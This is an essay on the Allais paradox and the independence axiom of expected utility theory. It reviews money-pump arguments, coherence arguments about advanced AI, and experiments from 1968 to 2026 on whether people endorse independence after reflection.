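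Sometimes the past does make a difference. In an example that Kendiukhov takes from an earlier LessWrong debate, a parent can give a car to only one of two children. The parent does not mind which child gets it, but would rather toss a coin than decide. Independence forbids this preference, because it requires a mixture of two equally good options to be exactly as good as either. If the coin favours the daughter, a parent who looked only ahead would still prefer tossing again to giving her the car, and would keep tossing forever. A sensible parent stops because the toss has already happened. The toss matters because it made the procedure fair. Machina's defence of the Allais choices needs a similar account of why a risk of winning nothing matters once it has passed, and that is harder to give.

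A resolute agent cannot be pumped, but that also leaves open whether an agent that does get pumped is irrational. *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), which concerns agents with cyclic preferences, grants that a resolute chooser cannot be exploited but denies that rationality requires resoluteness, suggesting that each action is rational or irrational on its own. It also questions whether exploitability proves irrationality. If not, even a successful pump gives the Allais chooser only a practical reason to change.

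### Redescribing the outcomes

A defender of expected utility can also grant that the Allais choices are sensible and deny that they violate independence. Getting nothing after passing up a sure fortune may be much more painful than getting nothing when that was likely anyway. If so, B's zero and D's zero are different outcomes and should not be in the same column of Allais's table.

This works, for example, with utilities of 0 for an ordinary zero, 0.9 for 100, 1 for 500, and −0.2 for the disappointing zero in B.

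- A: 0.9
- B: 0.10 × 1 + 0.89 × 0.9 + 0.01 × (−0.2) = 0.899
- C: 0.11 × 0.9 = 0.099
- D: 0.10 × 1 = 0.10

An expected utility maximizer with these utilities chooses A and D. The same approach works for the parent, who considers "the daughter gets the car after a fair toss" a better outcome than "the daughter gets the car".

Kendiukhov replies that adding features to the outcomes makes independence unfalsifiable, because some added feature can make any choices fit the axiom. If independence permits every pattern of choice, it cannot be used to show that any of them is irrational. If outcomes are just sums of money, independence does rule out some patterns, but the Allais choices are among them.

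The charge is right about unlimited redescription, but a specific claim about disappointment can be tested. One commenter on Kendiukhov's post proposed a test in which the prizes would go to a charity the chooser values, and the chooser would be certain never to learn the result. Disappointment could not then explain a preference for A and D. Another commenter said they would still make the Allais choices, but neither the proposer nor Thornley knew of a study that had tried this. Allais himself gave a reason other than disappointment. His prudent man values the guarantee when he chooses, whatever he might feel later.

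### From coherent agents to artificial ones

Some writers on AI safety use these arguments to predict how advanced AI will behave. Kendiukhov notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an influential figure on LessWrong, treats expected utility maximization as nearly axiomatic in his essays. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, reconstructs the argument for the prediction. An agent that does not maximize expected utility will, in at least some situations, do worse by its own standards than it could have, for instance by falling for a money pump. Advanced AI will tend to avoid such losses, because its makers, its own efforts and competition all push it to choose well. It will therefore come to maximize expected utility, at least roughly. Grace also discusses a further step, that such a system will consistently pursue goals, which could make it dangerous.

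No theorem establishes the opening claim about losses. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects axioms about preferences with a formula and does not address exploitation. Money-pump arguments do concern exploitation, but they need extra assumptions that an artificial agent might not satisfy, such as that it considers only what lies ahead. They usually also require that the agent can compare any two options. An agent that cannot compare some options is not an expected utility maximizer, but it can protect itself by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Allais would not have used this defense, since his minimal definition requires a complete ranking.

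Grace herself claims only that there is some pressure towards coherence, of unknown strength. She is answering Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, who pointed out that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. For example, a creature that lies on the ground twitching might want exactly those twitches. Grace replies that coherence depends on the preferences a system really has. If an assistant program wants its user to have money but keeps giving the money away for nothing, both the program and its makers have a reason to change it, even if an outsider could invent preferences that fit its behaviour. But she notes that hundreds of thousands of years have not made humans coherent, and gives the Allais paradox as an example. She adds that humans may be a poor guide, since computers have matched some achievements of human evolution and culture in far less time.

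Kendiukhov wants to drop expected utility for both people and machines, but the commenters found the positive case for this weaker than the logical point about Hammond. Kendiukhov's main example is ergodicity economics, a programme associated with the physicist Ole Peters, in which an agent maximizes the long-run growth rate of its wealth. One commenter observed that, for bets that multiply wealth, this amounts to maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth, so the agent is an ordinary expected utility maximizer. Kendiukhov answered that the rule changes when bets add fixed sums, so the ranking of two gambles can depend on what accompanies them. Another commenter noted that sticking to a plan proves nothing, since agents who obey independence also stick to their plans. Kendiukhov would need a case in which the growth-maximizing agent keeps to its plan even though it would deviate if it considered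 only what lies ahead, and the post does not contain one.

The other example is updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses one policy covering every situation it might face and keeps considering unrealized branches after it learns something new. This does conflict with looking only ahead, but a commenter objected that such an agent can still rank whole policies by expected utility and so obey independence at that level. Considering unrealized branches is therefore not enough to produce the Allais choices.

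Kendiukhov's defence of those choices also has a gap. The post's argument is that a large safety net in the shared branch makes it reasonable to take more risk elsewhere. In Allais's problem, the shared branch pays 100 in the first choice and nothing in the second, so this reasoning would favour B and C, the opposite of what Allais's prudent man chooses.

Mongin does not discuss AI, and his article bears on this debate only indirectly. Grace cites the Allais choices as a case of human incoherence. If Mongin is right, some of the people who make these choices are following a rule they are prepared to defend, so the choices alone do not show a defect that a better-designed agent would lack. But Mongin does not answer the money pump, and he sets the sequential debate aside as important but hard to connect with Allais's own defence. Anyone who wants to defend the Allais choices for an agent that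 faces a series of offers has to rely on Machina's or McClennen's answer.

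## Do people accept independence after reflection?

Savage changed one of his first answers after laying out the lottery tickets, while Allais stood by his. An experiment could show which of them most people would agree with once they understood the issue. With his "experimental definition of rationality," Allais also wanted to use the choices of rational people to determine what rationality permits.

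Mongin thinks experimenters should record what subjects think of general rules as well as what they choose, identify the rational subjects, and give weight to the rules those subjects accept. He expects this to shock anyone who thinks that facts about what people do cannot establish what they ought to do.

### Three procedures

The easiest procedure is to choose rational subjects beforehand. Allais did this by sending his questionnaire mainly to decision theorists, and he also questioned his students at the École des Mines, an elite engineering school. Critics have mocked him for treating reputations and exam results as signs of rationality, and Mongin thinks they have a point.

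Mongin prefers to use the experiment itself to identify the rational subjects. Subjects make choices, then judge general rules. They are irrational if they endorse a rule but keep violating it, or reject a rule but keep following it. This test applies his idea that a rational agent makes particular choices according to rules they are prepared to justify.

In a third procedure, the experimenter also uses the results to help define rationality. For example, subjects might judge rules differently alone and in groups, or the consistent subjects might be more prudent than average. The experimenter would then have to ask whether such traits are part of rationality or merely accompany it. Mongin only sketches this version and considers it closer to cognitive science than to decision theory.

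### The studies of 1968 to 1979

Four early studies came close to the second procedure, and Mongin wants decision theorists to revisit them. In the first, published in 1968, MacCrimmon tested 38 business people. After making Allais-type choices, they read two answers that supposedly came from other subjects. One chose B and D and defended independence, and the other chose A and D and appealed to certainty. Subjects wrote which answer they preferred and why, then repeated the exercise with small variations. In a final interview, the subjects moved towards independence.

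The interview is the weak point, because a subject can easily take an experimenter's clarification as a hint. MacCrimmon also did not report how many of the subjects who changed their minds ended up with choices that matched their reasons. And he assigned the prizes to states of the world, so his experiment tests the sure-thing principle more directly than it tests independence.

In a 1974 study, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky replaced the interview with a second round of choices. Their 29 subjects made hypothetical choices, read an argument against what they had chosen, and chose again. Those who had obeyed expected utility read an argument in Allais's style, and the others read one in Savage's. In the final round, 17 of the 29 made the Allais choices.

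A second experiment reversed the order, with another 39 people scoring the arguments before they chose. Their scores tended to favour Allais, but their choices clearly favoured expected utility. Slovic and Tversky could not reconcile the two experiments and drew no conclusion. The second result is awkward for Mongin's purposes because it suggests that many people approved of one argument and acted on the other.

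In another 1974 study, Herbert Moskowitz let subjects discuss the arguments among themselves between two rounds of choices. The subjects moved towards expected utility, though a significant proportion kept to the Allais choices.

MacCrimmon and Larsson's 1979 study was the most thorough, but it had only 19 subjects. They answered a wide range of choice problems, then scored general rules from 0 (complete disagreement) to 10 (complete agreement). Some rules restated axioms such as independence, and others contradicted them, including one that recommended certainty in some circumstances. The certainty rule scored higher on average than the rules based on expected utility. But most rules scored above 5, so subjects may have been inclined to agree with whatever they read.

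For the common ratio effect, where both probabilities shrink by the same factor, the choices of 3 subjects fitted the expected utility rules entirely, those of 4 fitted partly, and those of 12 clearly conflicted with them. Scores and choices roughly agreed, since the 12 rated the certainty rule notably higher than the expected utility rules, and the 3 rated the expected utility rules very slightly higher. Scores and choices did not agree for the common consequence effect, which the Allais paradox illustrates. Ten subjects always chose as expected utility requires, yet on average they rated its rules below the certainty rule.

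MacCrimmon and Larsson concluded that many careful and intelligent people violate some of the axioms even after reflection. Mongin thinks this supports Allais's strong conclusion, which requires only that there be some rational people whose own rules require the violation. But he can take only limited support from their data because, as he complains, they reported averages, which aren't enough to identify even one such person.

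Dorian Jullien (2017) made a similar point in *A la recherche de la signification perdue du paradoxe d'Allais*, a reply to the French version of Mongin's article. Jullien called Mongin's picture of these subjects' rationality "abusively reassuring" and objected that Mongin had conflated the two effects after distinguishing them, but he agreed that the experiments could inspire decision theorists. In his short reply, Mongin restated his view that behaviour can be evidence about norms. This defends his method but does not show that the 19 subjects were more consistent. Mongin's 2019 article reports the two effects separately and calls the common consequence data "unfortunately chaotic", so Jullien's criticism applies less to it.

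### Mongin's proposed experiment

Mongin would combine Slovic and Tversky's two rounds of choices with MacCrimmon and Larsson's general rules. Subjects would make choices, score the rules (perhaps after discussing them), and then face new choice problems. The experimenter would compare each person's final choices with the rules that person had endorsed.

Someone who begins with the Allais choices and then endorses independence counts as rational if they obey it in the final round, because they have corrected themselves as Savage did. They count as irrational if they go on violating it. Someone who instead endorses the certainty rule and keeps choosing by it also counts as rational, so both Savage and Allais would pass.

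A person might also repeat the same answers without thinking. To make this less likely, Mongin would use different problems in the final round, so that subjects have to apply their rule afresh. He knew of one attempt at such an experiment, in Vincent Eli's 2017 doctoral thesis. Among the subjects Eli classed as rational, more endorsed an Allais-style certainty rule than a rule based on expected utility. Mongin wanted someone to check this result with a wider set of rules.

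### Letting people choose their axioms

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked whether people regard their own violations of axioms as errors. They offered 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, rules based on six axioms. For each rule, subjects decided whether to apply it to their choices between lotteries or choose for themselves. The decision could affect their pay, and the lottery prizes ran up to 30 dollars. Coloured circles stood for the lotteries, so subjects had to judge each rule in general. They also saw the opposite of each axiom. Under the opposite of independence, someone who prefers p to q must choose the mixture containing q over the one containing p.

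In the experiment, 83 percent of subjects selected independence and 14 percent selected its opposite. But 75 percent of those who selected independence later violated it at least once. The experimenters showed these subjects the rule beside the conflicting choices and let them change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

Across all six axioms, subjects changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47 percent of conflicts and dropped the axiom in only 13 percent. Nielsen and Rehbeck therefore suggest that violations are often mistakes. The figures for independence support this view less. The table includes a follow-up with 500 people online.

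| Rule | Conflicts | Left standing | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% | 3% |
| Its opposite, laboratory | 29 | 38% | 28% | 24% | 10% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 40% | 24% | 31% | 5% |
| Its opposite, online | 216 | 41% | 22% | 31% | 6% |

In the laboratory, subjects who resolved the conflict between their choices and independence favoured independence by about two to one, but the largest group did not resolve it. Tiredness may partly explain this, since subjects in another version of the experiment resolved far fewer of their last conflicts than of their first. Some may also have seen no conflict, because the rule concerned mixtures of lotteries while the choices involved single draws. A subject who rejects the principle of compound lotteries could therefore endorse the rule and keep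 the same choices.

The online results are more damaging. People changed their choices to fit the opposite of independence as often as they did to fit independence. A change towards independence is therefore weak evidence that someone finds the axiom compelling, because some people will apparently follow any rule they are shown. Subjects who scored above average on a test of cognitive reflection, which uses questions with tempting wrong answers, did not favour the axiom either. They changed their choices in 27 percent of conflicts and dropped independence in 30 percent, compared with 36 and 17 percent for those who scored below average.

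Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed these data so that people with many conflicts would not count for more than people with few. They found that subjects revised their choices to fit an axiom more often than to fit its opposite in only two cases, transitivity, which is part of the ordering axiom, and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Despite its name, the latter is separate from the independence axiom. It requires someone who picks p from p, q and r to pick it from p and q as well. They found no such difference for the independence axiom in either sample. Their new experiment, with 451 people, covers only the independence of irrelevant alternatives, so it provides no direct evidence on Allais's problem.

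Bayle and colleagues conclude that people who violate independence are better understood as rejecting it. They also suggest that the axiom may be too complex for people to recognize when they violate it. That is a different explanation, because someone who has not noticed a conflict has not rejected the axiom. Outright rejection fits the table poorly, because people kept independence as a rule they wanted to follow in at least 71 percent of conflicts in each sample.

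### Arguing with people about their choices

Bayle and colleagues cite two recent experiments by the economists Humphrey and Kruse as evidence that violations survive reflection. The first repeated Slovic and Tversky's test of the sure-thing principle with 147 paid subjects. The display resembled Savage's and had 100 numbered tickets, 75 of which paid the same whichever option the subject chose. As in the original test, subjects read an argument against their first answers before choosing a second time.

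Before the arguments, 60 of the 147 people violated independence, split roughly evenly between the Allais choices and the reverse. The arguments barely changed the number of violators, which rose to 61 (about 41 percent), but made their choices much more uniform, with 50 making the Allais choices and only 11 the reverse.

Each subject read only one argument, so these 50 people did not weigh both sides and choose Allais's. Of the 50, 31 had at first obeyed the principle and then read the case for violating it. The other 19 had read the case for obeying it and ended with the Allais choices anyway. A larger share of readers switched sides after Savage's argument (32 of 60) than after Allais's (31 of 87). Half of those 32, however, had started from the reverse choices, which nobody defended to them. Some people would also have switched without reading anything, since answers to these questions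 vary from one occasion to the next. The best evidence for Allais here is the 19, who are a substantial minority of those who read Savage's argument but far fewer than 50.

### A test of branch independence

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed Nielsen and Rehbeck's design and got nearly the opposite result. Of the four axioms they tested, the relevant one is branch independence. It requires that when two lotteries give the same payoff with the same probability, replacing that payoff in both with another does not change which lottery the agent prefers. The Allais choices violate this directly, because the two pairs of lotteries differ only in such a shared payoff. Branch independence is narrower than full independence and involves no lotteries over lotteries, so a subject cannot violate it merely by rejecting the principle of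 compound lotteries.

The experiment left out the opposite axioms, whose presence may have made the real ones look good by comparison. It showed subjects what each lottery would pay on every possible draw, so they could see what they might regret. At the end, all subjects reviewed their verdict on each axiom alongside all their relevant choices, whether or not the two conflicted.

Of 237 students in Bonn, 40 percent endorsed branch independence at the start, compared with 82 percent in Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory. The Bonn researchers called a violation intentional if the person kept violating the axiom and finally declined to endorse it, and a mistake if the person revised the choices and finally endorsed it. Of the 64 cases that fitted either description, 58 were intentional. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory, nobody responded to any of the 22 conflicts over branch independence by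 simply dropping the axiom.

The two groups of researchers were partly counting different people. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to subjects who had endorsed an axiom and then broken it, which excluded anyone who disliked the axiom from the start. When Herweg and colleagues restricted their own data to initial endorsers, the intentional share for branch independence fell from 91 to 62.5 percent. The lottery format mattered less. When another 112 students saw Nielsen and Rehbeck's plainer format, the share was still 86.5 percent.

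The two designs also treat inaction differently. Nielsen and Rehbeck classify a person who endorses an axiom, breaks it and then changes nothing as an unresolved case, while Herweg and colleagues classify a person who declines an axiom, breaks it and then changes nothing as an intentional violator. Either person may just have wanted to finish. Herweg and colleagues respond that 29 percent of intentional violations, across all four axioms, involved a change of mind about the axiom, compared with 3 percent of mistakes. In the other roughly 70 percent of intentional violations, the subject could still have gone through the last stage without thinking. Mongin hoped to reduce this problem by setting new choices.

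Other ways of prompting reflection have moved people towards expected utility. Herweg and colleagues cite a study by Daniel Benjamin, Miles Kimball and a co-author, who showed people their conflicting answers to simple and compound versions of the same problem and found that, on average, they revised towards independence. Experiments that let people reconsider earlier choices without mentioning an axiom have also tended to find greater consistency with expected utility.

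### Would a foolish rule pass?

Even a perfect version of Mongin's experiment would count people as rational if they consistently followed a foolish rule. Suppose someone always takes the lottery with the better chance of the largest prize, and considers smaller prizes only to break ties. Offered 100 million for certain or a one-in-a-million chance of 500 million, they take the gamble. They endorse this rule, defend it and never depart from it, so they pass Mongin's test. They also satisfy Allais's minimal definition of rationality and obey independence, and the only standard axiom they violate is continuity. Yet hardly anyone would want their endorsement to count in the rule's favour.

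Some people endorse rules that nobody could follow, such as the opposite of independence, which a quarter of Nielsen and Rehbeck's online subjects selected. Suppose you prefer Rome to Oslo. The rule then requires you to prefer a half chance of Oslo to a half chance of Rome. If you halve both chances again, the rule reverses your preference again, so you must prefer a quarter chance of Rome. But if you apply the rule directly to the original pair, you must prefer a quarter chance of Oslo. An experiment with only a few choice problems could easily miss this contradiction. Mongin suggests checking whether the rules a person endorses are consistent, which would help if the experimenter explored their consequences far enough.

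Confusion probably explains many of these endorsements. Subjects who scored higher on Nielsen and Rehbeck's comprehension questions were more likely to select independence and less likely to select its opposite. Pressure to please the experimenter is harder to detect. The opposite axioms show that laboratory subjects did not agree to everything, but a student may still guess which of two rules an economist would approve of. An experimenter who sees only endorsements and choices cannot always distinguish someone who understands independence and rejects it from someone who never understood it.

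Endorsement is better suited to testing claims about what reasonable people accept. Savage claimed that nobody would want to violate his principles, so one person who understands them and deliberately violates them is enough to refute the claim. The 19 subjects who read Savage's argument and still ended with the Allais choices are plausible counterexamples, if they understood it. But they may not have heard the money-pump argument, and someone unmoved by crossing out tickets might still change their mind on learning that the same preferences could cost them money.
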